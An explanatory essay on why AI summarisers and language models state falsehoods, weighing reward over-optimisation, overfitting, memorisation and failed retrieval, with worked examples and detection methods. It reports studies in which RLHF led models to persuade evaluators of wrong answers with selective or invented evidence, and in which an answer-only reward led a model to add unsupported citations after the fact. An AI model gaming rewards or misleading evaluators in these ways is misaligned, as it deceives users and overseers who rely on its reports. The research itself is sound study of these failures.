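| 25 | 625 | −0.55 |

A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see it rise throughout. At a divergence of 400 the policy is no better than before training, and at 625 it is considerably worse. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and reducing β to 0.075 in this example moves the peak to a divergence of about 400 and doubles its height to 1.5.

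Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. The curve for this method is d × (α − βd). They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. The decline is therefore not limited to PPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO. They measured quality using GPT-4's judgments.

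A reward model's errors can contribute to this curve in two ways. Suppose its score is the sum of true quality and random error, and the two vary equally. Then a summary that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is luck. This makes the gains smaller than they look, but it never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a second kind of error, which occurs on responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher, well past the length that anyone wants. Similarly, if labellers had liked summaries with names and figures, training might lead the policy to supply more of them than the source contains.

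A stronger KL penalty didn't help much in these experiments. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no higher gold scores than those trained without it, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

More comparisons do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement that a given amount of preference data can support:

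gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With the 65,000 comparisons of the Reddit project and p at its maximum of 1, the logarithm is 11.8, so increasing the divergence beyond 11.8 does not raise the ceiling. Doubling the comparisons to 130,000 raises the ceiling by only 3%. The derivation assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others', so these figures are only a rough guide to real summaries. However, in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, gains did grow with the square root of the logarithm of M, and the fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

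None of this work directly measures factual errors. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model's score is treated as the truth by definition. If the gold model gives the same score to a summary whether it says 2 million or 3 million, a policy that writes the wrong figure is not penalised on either scale. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the separate problem that labellers may choose an option that only appears to be what they want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

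### Errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) examined how people judge the output of language models. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistencies. The researchers then generated responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertive wording changed how many factual errors annotators reported, so a confident response could look more accurate than it was. People also preferred the more assertive responses.

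Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. An assertive style is harmful when it makes readers less likely to check a claim, but it is not an error in itself, since the correct sentence "the council approved 2 million pounds" is as assertive as the false version.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to detect, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used questions about long passages from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS, because both have known answers that they could compare with people's judgments. They recruited evaluators from universities and the freelancing site Upwork, and gave them a few minutes to judge whether each answer was right. The answers came from the same model before and after RLHF.

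After RLHF, the evaluators approved of more answers, but the model was no better at answering correctly. Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions the model had answered wrongly both before and after training, so that a change in difficulty could not explain the result. On these, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for QuALITY and 18.3 points for APPS. On QuALITY, some of the new answers supported a wrong conclusion with evidence that was picked selectively from the passage or invented.

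This is the most direct evidence for the gaming view, because approval and correctness diverged in the same model. QuALITY also resembles summarisation because most evaluators don't have time to read the whole text containing the evidence. The result would probably be weaker for short sources. A labeller can check the three sentences of the Harwick article in seconds, and Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, who also worked with short texts, rated the feedback models higher for accuracy. The gaming view therefore predicts more trouble with summaries of long reports, patient records and legal files than of brief news items.

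### Rewards for accuracy

If raters miss factual errors, a natural remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, using a reward from an entailment model like those in automatic detectors. Human judges found the resulting summaries more faithful to their sources, more concise, and better at selecting the important points.

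But an entailment reward can also be gamed. A summary that copies a sentence from the article is almost certain to pass, and so is one that claims very little. "Harwick town council met on Tuesday" is faithful to the article but doesn't help a reader who wants to know about the pool. Roit and colleagues found that more consistent summaries could also copy more or tell readers less, so the researchers had to balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original summariser. These failures are less harmful than invention because a reader can see that a summary is thin.

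A reward for correct answers can have a worse effect. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. The model searched guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, listed claims with citations to what it had found, and then answered. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

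| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for correct answers only | Reward that also requires support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Composite score (0 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Factual support (0 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Claims uncited or unsupported by their citation | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |

With the answer-only reward, accuracy and the composite score both rose, but the share of claims without proper support nearly doubled. The composite averaged five ratings by GPT-5.5, and gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the fall in factual support, so a developer who looked only at the composite would have seen steady improvement.

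The model had apparently learned to answer from knowledge stored in its parameters and add citations afterwards. To check this, the researchers replaced its retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for the model in the last column.

That last model received a reward for a correct answer only if an entailment classifier judged that the cited passages supported every claim. The researchers expected that it might cite many passages to raise the chance that one would fit, so they also penalized each search. They evaluated the results with a different model from the training classifier, and physicians confirmed the direction and rough size of the differences. When the researchers removed the strict condition but kept a smaller bonus for supported claims, the share of unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8%.

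The experiment shows that training can raise accuracy while making explanations less faithful. It counts uncited claims as unsupported even if they are true, so it doesn't measure false statements. It also doesn't involve summaries, where the model is given the source and can't avoid the evidence by searching badly. A closer parallel would be a summariser rewarded for correctly answering a few test questions about the source. It could get those answers right and fill the rest of the summary with plausible material, because the rest wouldn't affect its reward.

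### Whether models that never had a reward refute the view

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and counts invented justifications and fabricated reasoning as forms of reward hacking. Its "proxy compression hypothesis" is that developers want many things, such as truth, safety and a suitable tone, but a reward model reduces them to a single number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. For example, a checker that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish a valid proof from a made-up argument, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

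Wang and colleagues distinguish hacks by what the model exploits. A model may exploit surface features, such as length or flattery, or take a shortcut that leaves the visible result intact, such as inventing its reasoning. It may also exploit known weaknesses in its human or automated judge, or tamper with the tests themselves. A wrong figure in a summary would usually belong with the invented reasoning, since it looks like the product of careful reading. The scheme is useful for sorting cases, but it is a hypothesis that the survey applies to other people's results. It also defines reward hacking so broadly, even including overfitting to benchmarks, that it can't help a developer decide whether a particular error came from the reward or from something else.

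The obvious objection is that models invent facts without any reward training. The systems that Maynez and colleagues tested on BBC articles had learned only to predict text, yet they hallucinated in most of their summaries. BART, also trained without a reward model, inferred nationalities from names. If hallucinations are common without reward training, the reward can't be their cause in general.

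Defenders of the gaming view can accept this. Their claim is about errors that reward training adds, or could have removed but didn't. The policy starts with the SFT model's habits, including bad ones, and training makes each habit more or less common depending on how it scores. On this account, next-word prediction produces the errors, and reward training removes the obvious ones but leaves the convincing ones.

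The reply is strong for added errors, because Wen and colleagues compared a single model before and after RLHF, and Chen, Zhang and Cai did the same with their answer-only reward. The models' earlier training therefore can't explain the changes. The reply is weaker for errors that training left in place. Suppose a summariser called 5% of split votes unanimous before RLHF and still does so afterwards. If the false version scored no better than the true one, RLHF has left an old fault uncorrected, which isn't reward hacking. The error counts as reward hacking only if correcting it would have lowered the model's reward, as correcting "friend" to "phone" did in the Reddit summary.

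## The view that the model has overfitted or memorised

A summariser can also make mistakes because it has learned its training articles too closely. On this view, the false "unanimously" in the Harwick summary comes from other council reports in the training data, and explaining it requires neither a faulty reward nor an incentive to guess.

### Training error and held-out error

Suppose a researcher trains a summariser on 1,000 council reports, going through the same reports again and again. At intervals she has it summarise those reports and 1,000 others that it has never seen, and counts how often it gets the vote wrong. The figures here are invented:

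| Passes through the training reports | Votes wrong in training reports | Votes wrong in new reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 4 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 2% | 19% |
| 30 | 0% | 26% |

Overfitting in the strict sense begins somewhere after the fourth pass, when the model keeps improving on the training reports but gets worse on new ones. At the fourth pass it already does better on the training reports, but that gap alone isn't overfitting, because the extra training has still helped with new reports. A model that got 25% of votes wrong on both training and new reports would be poor but not overfitted. A developer can avoid overfitting by ending training after the fourth pass, which is called early stopping.

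A model has memorised a fact or phrase from its training text if it can reproduce it. This is often useful, as when a model correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Memorisation amounts to overfitting only when it makes the model worse on new examples.

### A columnist who is not in the article

The best evidence that memorised text gets into summaries comes from Steen and Markert, who ran their seven summarisers on articles from the Wall Street Journal and the Xinhua news agency. The versions of BART and PEGASUS trained on XSum often began with "In our series of letters from African - American journalists, writer and columnist", followed by a name and a short summary, although the articles belonged to no such series. The name BART hallucinated most often was that of Farai Sevenzo, a BBC contributor. It appeared 352 times in BART's output and 44 times in PEGASUS's.

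Those figures count the name rather than the formula. BART named Sevenzo 352 times across 13,660 texts, or about once in every 39 summaries. But each article appeared in 20 versions, so as few as 18 original articles could account for all the mentions.

Sevenzo was never among the ten most frequent inventions of the versions trained on CNN/Daily Mail. They inserted CNN contributors instead, such as Bob Greene and David Frum. The articles were the same in both cases, so the fine-tuning data must have made the difference. XSum could have this effect if a BBC column began every instalment the same way, because the column would then supply the same reference summary many times. Nothing in the body of the column would predict that sentence, so the model could lower its training loss only by memorising it. This is an inference from the wording, but it is hard to think of another reason why two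 separately built models would credit American business news to the same columnist.

Whether the models had overfitted is less clear. The strict test is how they perform on new examples of the same task, here new BBC articles. The formula might often be correct on those, since some would be instalments of the column. If the formula works on BBC articles but fails on Wall Street Journal articles, the model transfers badly to a different kind of text. That is a serious fault for anyone summarising the Journal, but it does not show that further training made the model worse at the task it was learning.

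### Learning new facts late in training

The evidence of overfitting is much better in question answering. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out which answers the model already knew, they first collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples and both the model's most likely answer and random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions.

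They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions did not overlap with the fine-tuning questions, so the model could answer them only with facts learned in pretraining.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | New questions right, stopped early | New questions right, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly some of the time before fine-tuning | 43.6% | 43.2% |
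| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 passes the model answered every training question correctly. In the lower two rows, accuracy on new questions, measured the same way, fell as training accuracy rose to 100%, which is overfitting in the strict sense. The top row serves as a control, because the model learned those examples just as completely but its accuracy on new questions barely fell. Repetition alone therefore did not cause the drop in the lower rows.

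The timing also points to the unknown facts. The model learned them far more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on new questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but a large one after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

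accuracy on new questions = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k is the number of known examples that the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half raises u from 0 to 0.5 and lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The fall in the middle row was 4.2 points.

The model also got worse at questions it had previously answered reliably. Before fine-tuning, it answered some questions correctly with all ten sets of worked examples. When it was trained only on unknown facts, it still answered 95.6% of such questions correctly if training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes. The training never contradicted this knowledge, so the model had presumably not lost all of it, but it no longer used it reliably. Learning where unfamiliar places are could also make the model worse at other kinds of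 question, such as who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues call this a form of overfitting and suggest that the model learns to produce answers that have no basis in what it knows. To check whether relabelling would help, they replaced the answer to every unknown question in the half-and-half training set with "I don't know". Trained on the original answers, the model had tried every test question and got 57% wrong at the early stop and 61% after 50 passes. Trained on the new ones, it declined about four questions in ten and got 22% of all test questions wrong at the early stop and 21% after 50 passes. It also gave fewer right answers, about 36% at the early stop instead of 43%.

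So the same decline can count as overfitting and as the habit of blind guessing that Kang and colleagues described. Overfitting refers to the pattern in the error rates, and blind guessing to the behaviour behind it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another possibility from Sun and colleagues, who found that once a model learns a new answer, that answer becomes more probable even in contexts where it is irrelevant. A columnist's name that turns up in unrelated business news would fit this description.

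The experiment used one model and short questions, and it treated wrong answers as a proxy for hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues say that longer texts would need separate tests. Still, if a BBC reference summary adds a first name that is neither in the article nor part of what the model has already learned, it is much the same kind of training example as an unknown fact.

### When memory overrides the text

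Memorised facts can also displace what the source says. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests this with prompts that contradict something the model has learned, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland, and then ask for the fact. Models gave the memorised answer more often when the subject or the false answer was more frequent. The effect varied between models, and rephrasing the question or adding unrelated prose to the prompt could change the result considerably. Post-training moved some model families towards the prompt's answer and others towards the memorised one.

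These were factual questions rather than summaries, but if the result carries over, a summariser should be more likely to contradict an article about Poland than one about Harwick, whose council probably isn't in its training data. A memorised fact could explain the change from 2 million pounds to 3 million only if another council's swimming pool had cost 3 million.

This is not overfitting either. Warsaw is the right answer in almost any new text about the Polish capital, so memorising it reduces a model's errors on new examples. The same applies to an example that Zahraei and colleagues use to define silent correction, in which a document contains the claim that 2+2=5 and the summary reads, "A study confirmed that 2+2=4". The summary is unfaithful because the model applied a rule that holds everywhere. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it reports the mistaken claim and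 adds a separate warning. Memory for particular facts cannot explain every case in which a model overrides its source, since BART also assigned wrong nationalities to people whose names came from outside Wikipedia.

### A bad habit learned well

Models trained on XSum learn to add details that the article lacks because the summaries in their training examples do the same. Some people attribute this to overfitting, but the models also do it with articles they have never seen, so they have generalised the pattern.

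Steen and Markert's figures show how much the fine-tuning examples matter. Of the people named in summaries by the XSum version of BART, 51% did not match anyone in the source, compared with 5% for the CNN/Daily Mail version. The difference per summary is smaller, about threefold, because the XSum version named fewer people. In 100 summaries it named about 27 people, 14 of them unsupported, while the other version named about 97, 4 or 5 of them unsupported. The matching was automatic, and a hand check across all the systems found that 13 of 40 names flagged as unsupported were in the source. Still, a threefold difference between two versions of one model is hard to attribute to anything but their fine-tuning. Part of it will be due to memorised columnists and part to a general tendency to add names.

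Whether this habit counts as overfitting can depend on the measure. For example, the reference summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith's selection supplies the year 2016. A model that sees such an article often enough in training will memorise the year and get it right, but it has to guess the year for a new article about another candidate. If a researcher checks whether the added years are true, the model may improve on training articles and get worse on new ones, which would be overfitting. If she checks whether the article supports them, the model fails on both sets. Maynez and colleagues counted hallucinations only in summaries of articles held back from training, so their results can't show whether this is overfitting.

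Early stopping helps against overfitting, as it did for Gekhman and colleagues, but it won't help much against flawed reference summaries, because the model can learn the wrong thing from them on the first pass.

### Reward models that fit their comparisons too closely

In RLHF, the reward model can also overfit. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers. With that many weights, the reward model can almost always get 4,000 comparisons right, even if the labellers chose at random. In practice, developers adjust all of the language model's weights, which may number in the billions, so even 65,000 comparisons don't rule out overfitting.

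Suppose labellers don't care whether a summary contains a certain word, and in each of five comparisons only one of the two summaries contains it. The chance that the summary with the word wins every time is 1 in 32. Among 1,000 such words, about 31 will have a perfect record by luck. If "unanimously" is one of them, the reward model may give a higher score to any summary that contains it. Reinforcement learning will then make the word more common, including in summaries of split votes. An overfitted reward model could therefore lead to fluent falsehoods even if the labellers had checked every fact.

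Developers do find that reward models overfit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that a reward model overfitted after a single pass through the comparisons when they were all shuffled together. Each labelling task had produced several closely related comparisons, so the model was trained on much the same material repeatedly within that pass.

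The supervised model in the same project also overfitted by the standard measure. Its loss on held-out examples was lowest after one pass through the training data, but people preferred its responses after more passes. A rising loss doesn't prove that a model's summaries contain more errors, because one confident mistake can raise the average loss even when the model gets more words right. For example, a held-out reference summary might have ten words. At first the model gives the right word a probability of 0.6 in eight cases and 0.3 in the other two, where it ranks another word higher. Its average loss is 0.65. Later it gives the right word a probability of 0.95 in nine cases and 0.001 in the tenth. Its top choice is now right nine times instead of eight, but its average loss has risen to 0.74.

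Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested what happens when a policy trains against an overfitted reward model. They split their comparisons of chat responses into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies to score well with the first reward model and used the second only to check the results. The two models' scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

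Lucky phrases would produce this pattern. A phrase that won all its comparisons by chance in one half of the data will usually do about average in the other half, so the second reward model doesn't score it higher. But the growing gap is weaker evidence than the decline that Gekhman and colleagues measured. The strict definition requires the second reward model's scores to fall, not just lag behind.

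The experiment also can't detect faults that both halves share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If labellers throughout the project overlooked wrong sums of money, both reward models would score "3 million pounds" as highly as "2 million pounds". Suppose the first reward model gives a policy's summaries an average score of 2.0, the second gives them 1.5, and careful readers, using the same scale, give them 0.8. The experiment would reveal only the 0.5 gap between the two reward models, not the 0.7 gap between the second model and the readers.

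Bai and colleagues describe an error that may well be of the shared kind. One response to a question about how American presidential elections work said only that it didn't know. The other fluently explained that there were 270 electors and that a candidate needed at least 250 votes, when in fact there are 538 electors and a candidate needs 270 votes. The reward models scored the fluent response much higher. Anthropic researchers had written both responses by hand, whereas the training comparisons contained only text by models, and Bai and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the failure. If they are right, training on another random half of the same comparisons would not have helped.

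### Overfitting and over-optimisation

*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, separates two problems that researchers often confuse. A model overfits when it learns its training examples instead of the general pattern, so the same measure gives different results on training data and new data. In over-optimisation, two different measures diverge. The policy gets better at earning reward, and would earn it on new documents too, but the reward no longer tracks what people want.

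By this criterion, Stiennon and colleagues were right to call the decline in their experiment over-optimisation and wrong to write "overfits" in the caption, because their graph compares two measures, the reward model's predictions and labellers' preferences. They also mention that the same decline occurs when the target is ROUGE. ROUGE is a fixed formula that isn't trained on comparisons, so it can't overfit them, yet summaries chosen to maximise it stopped improving sooner, and at a lower quality, than summaries chosen by the reward model.

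Other results from the same project are evidence against overfitting as the main problem. When trained on the same comparisons, larger reward models predicted held-out preferences better than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise. The larger of the two main reward models was trained only on Reddit posts, but it agreed with labellers on news articles 66.5% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). The larger policy, also trained on Reddit, summarised news almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. A system that had merely fitted its Reddit data would not have done so well on news. However, these results come from the final models, whereas the graph of the decline used an earlier reward model, which may have overfitted more.

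The experiment by Bai and colleagues is harder to classify. They call the divergence overfitting, say that the policy has been "over-optimized", and elsewhere suggest that such failures are an instance of reward hacking. Lambert classes it as over-optimisation. Yet two reward models trained on random halves of the same comparisons are nearly one measure on two sets of data. Overfitting and over-optimisation are compatible if the reward model has overfitted its half of the comparisons and the policy has over-optimised against that reward model. Lambert lists overfitting in the reward model as one of several possible sources of over-optimisation, along with reward models that can't represent people's preferences and errors in training the policy. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the overfitting, but they would not correct a mistake that most labellers make.

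Stock phrases can come from memorisation or from training on a reward. Earlier in the Anthropic project, many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to a reward that was too easy to obtain by being harmless. The pattern looks like BART's repeated crediting of articles to Farai Sevenzo, but BART had no reward model.

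## Whether the model had the right information when it wrote the wrong statement

The views described so far differ on what information the model had when it made its mistake. If it was guessing, the right information was missing or went unused. In one form of the reward-hacking view, the information was present, but training had made a different statement more likely because it scored better.

At least four different things could have produced the wrong sum in the Harwick summary:

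| Case | How "3 million pounds" could arise |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | The software cut off the article before the sum, and the model filled the gap. |
| The model has the fact but fails to retrieve it | The model processed "2 million", but the figure had little influence by the time it wrote the sum. |
| The source has the fact, but the model follows its parametric knowledge | Most of the swimming pools in its training text cost 3 million pounds. |
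| The model represents the fact and states otherwise | Its internal state marks 2 million as the sum, but raters preferred "3 million" in training. |

The wrong sentence is the same in all four cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. They ask the model again, change its prompt, or examine its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). Most of this research uses short factual questions because they have a single right answer.

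### Facts that a model stores but fails to retrieve

A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested how common such failures are, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text up to the answer and asked it to continue the text, or to answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task, and as known only if it was right more than half the time on each of four ordinary questions, two of them in the reverse direction.

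GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33% without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. The best models had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of the obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a model has stored a fact if it passes one of two tests but knows it only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would be counted as storing 99% of the facts and knowing only 66%. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. The gain from reasoning is better evidence of failed retrieval, because it is measured on the same questions by the same standard.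 These results don't refute the theorem about birthdays that occur at most once in the training text, since developers probably train their models on Wikipedia pages.

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues looked for questions that a model could answer but sometimes got wrong. They asked three small models each question six times. They treated a model as knowing the fact if all six answers were right and as not knowing it if all six were wrong, and set aside the questions in between. Then they changed the prompt. Mistral 7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when they prompted it for factual and precise answers.

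With prompts of that kind, the models got 4 to 12% of the known questions wrong. They got 11 to 24% wrong when the prompt contained wrong answers to three other questions. The first kind of prompt also had one worked example instead of three, so its wording may not explain all the errors.

Whether the model had the right information affects how well prompting can correct the error. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected between 9 and 51% of the errors on facts the models had, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors on facts they lacked.

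### Semantic entropy

A model with no firm basis for an answer will often give a different one each time it is asked. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test for confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random numbers the software uses to choose each word.

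Suppose a researcher asks a model five times how much Harwick council approved. The answers are "2 million pounds", "£2m", "The council approved 2 million pounds", "3 million pounds" and "£3m". A program groups answers that mean the same, which it tests by checking whether each implies the other in the context of the question. Here it finds two groups, with shares of 3/5 and 2/5. The semantic entropy is

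−Σ p(c) ln p(c) = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Without the grouping, the five wordings would count as five different answers and the entropy would be ln 5, or 1.61, although the model is only undecided between two sums.

| Five answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say 2 million | 0 |
| Three say 2 million, two say 3 million | 0.67 |
| Each gives a different sum | 1.61 |
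| All say 3 million | 0 |

The full method also weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but simply counting the answers worked about as well. For longer texts, the program splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer them from scratch. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 minor public figures, and the method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

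In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer to short questions, the wrong answer had higher semantic entropy 79% of the time. It had higher entropy based on exact wording 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The main limitation, shown in the last row of the table, is that a model that always says 3 million has zero entropy, whether it learned the figure from bad data or from a reward. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude both kinds of error, including cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They attribute high entropy to missing knowledge, but a model that stores a fact and retrieves it only sometimes would also give varied answers.

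Farquhar and colleagues' work is also difficult to apply to summaries, because a summariser always has at least part of its source. Some of their questions came with a passage containing the answer, but they withheld it because models that had the passage made too few mistakes to study. They mention summarisation only as a possible extension.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues show that models are often certain even when they get a known fact wrong. The researchers again chose questions that a model could answer, then put them in a new setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. They measured certainty by semantic entropy and by two measures based on the probabilities of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word). Between 10 and 40% of the errors were above the level of certainty that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

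These confident errors were more consistent than chance would explain. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, the confident errors in two different settings overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random samples of errors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made certainty a less reliable sign of a correct answer. The original Mistral model gave about a fifth of its errors a probability of at least 0.5, while the tuned version gave about a fifth of its errors at least 0.9. *HACK* (2025), a later scheme for classifying hallucinations, therefore treats knowledge and certainty as separate questions, which allows for a model that has the right information but is confident of the wrong answer.

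### What activations can show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's output from its activations. To build one for errors, researchers mark a set of the model's answers right or wrong and, for each answer, record the activations from one layer at one token as a list of numbers h. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) estimates the chance that the answer is right.

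Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token it reads. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token to probe is "Hartford". On trivia questions answered by Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe at the answer ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 71% for a probe at the last token of the response.

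Orgad and colleagues then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to select one answer. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave no answer consistently. The activations must have contained information about which answer was right that the model's usual answer did not reflect. The researchers suggest that training to predict likely words may override whatever in the model favours true answers.

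The probe learned from the researchers' labels which patterns go with right answers, but the experiment does not show that the model itself uses those patterns. So although this looks like the fourth case in the table of causes, a model that represents one thing and states another, the experiment does not establish that it is.

The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Unless two tasks needed similar skills, a probe trained on one rarely did better on the other than a simple measure based on output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct ways of encoding truthfulness. A probe trained on trivia might therefore be useless for summaries, although they suggest that probing the most important names in a summary could work.

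Work on models that write from supplied material is more relevant. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes to find hallucinated passages in three such tasks. The probes identified responses that contained hallucinations better than an expert annotator did. But they transferred poorly between tasks, and a probe trained on errors that people had inserted did badly on errors that models had made.

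In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) question whether the probes detect truth at all. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" can use that association to say correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. If the model produces both sentences in the same way, its activations will look much the same too.

To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information from a person's name to the point where the model predicts the answer. They classed an error as associated with the name if blocking changed the prediction more than it did, on average, for right answers. For Llama 3 8B, detectors ranked unassociated errors correctly 86 to 93% of the time, but associated errors only 48 to 69% of the time, which at the low end is no better than chance. Training the model to refuse questions it would get wrong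 worked for 82% of unassociated errors and 33% of associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not the answer is true. Some of the similarity between associated errors and right answers comes from their sorting method, but their other interventions supported the same conclusion. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. BART's claim that Jung Lee was South Korean is probably an associated error, so a probe could easily miss it.

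Across 12 models and four sets of questions, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes between two truthfulness signals, one that depends on information from the question and one that depends on the answer alone. The second is another reason for caution, because it may reflect only how plausible the answer looks. For example, "The council unanimously approved the repair" looks plausible to anyone who has not read the article.

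### When the source and the model's memory disagree

For a summariser, the most useful experiment gives the model a source that contradicts what it has learned, as Ladhak and colleagues did for nationality with altered biographies. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) instead uses recent news articles that conflict with the model's stored knowledge, which is closer to real use, and has human judges classify the errors. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) extends the test to conflicts over names and other entities in any subject. Researchers can tell whether a summary follows the source or the model's stored knowledge because they know what both contain.

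Transformers have attention layers, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's stored knowledge. One proposed explanation, ReDeEP, which *InterpDetect* (2025) develops further, is that hallucinations arise when the later feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge and attention gives too little weight to the supplied text. ReDeEP deals with answers based on retrieved documents, which resemble summaries in that the model has a source.

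*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports something similar for a model trained to stay closer to the text it receives. The trained model's representations of that text were almost the same as the original model's, but its representations of stored knowledge were very different. The researchers infer that the training made the model less confident in its memory without changing how well it read the text. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing patterns of activations, which doesn't demonstrate the cause.

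Hallucinations in summaries may differ from those in machine translation, where the model typically almost ignores the source and its attention shows this. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that summarisation models often attend to the right words and still distort them, so an attention-based detector carries over only partly from translation to summarisation. If the Harwick summariser had attended closely to "2 million" just before writing "3 million", this would rule out the cut-off article as the cause, but it would not distinguish a retrieval failure from the influence of memory or of a reward.

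### When a model's claims part from its beliefs

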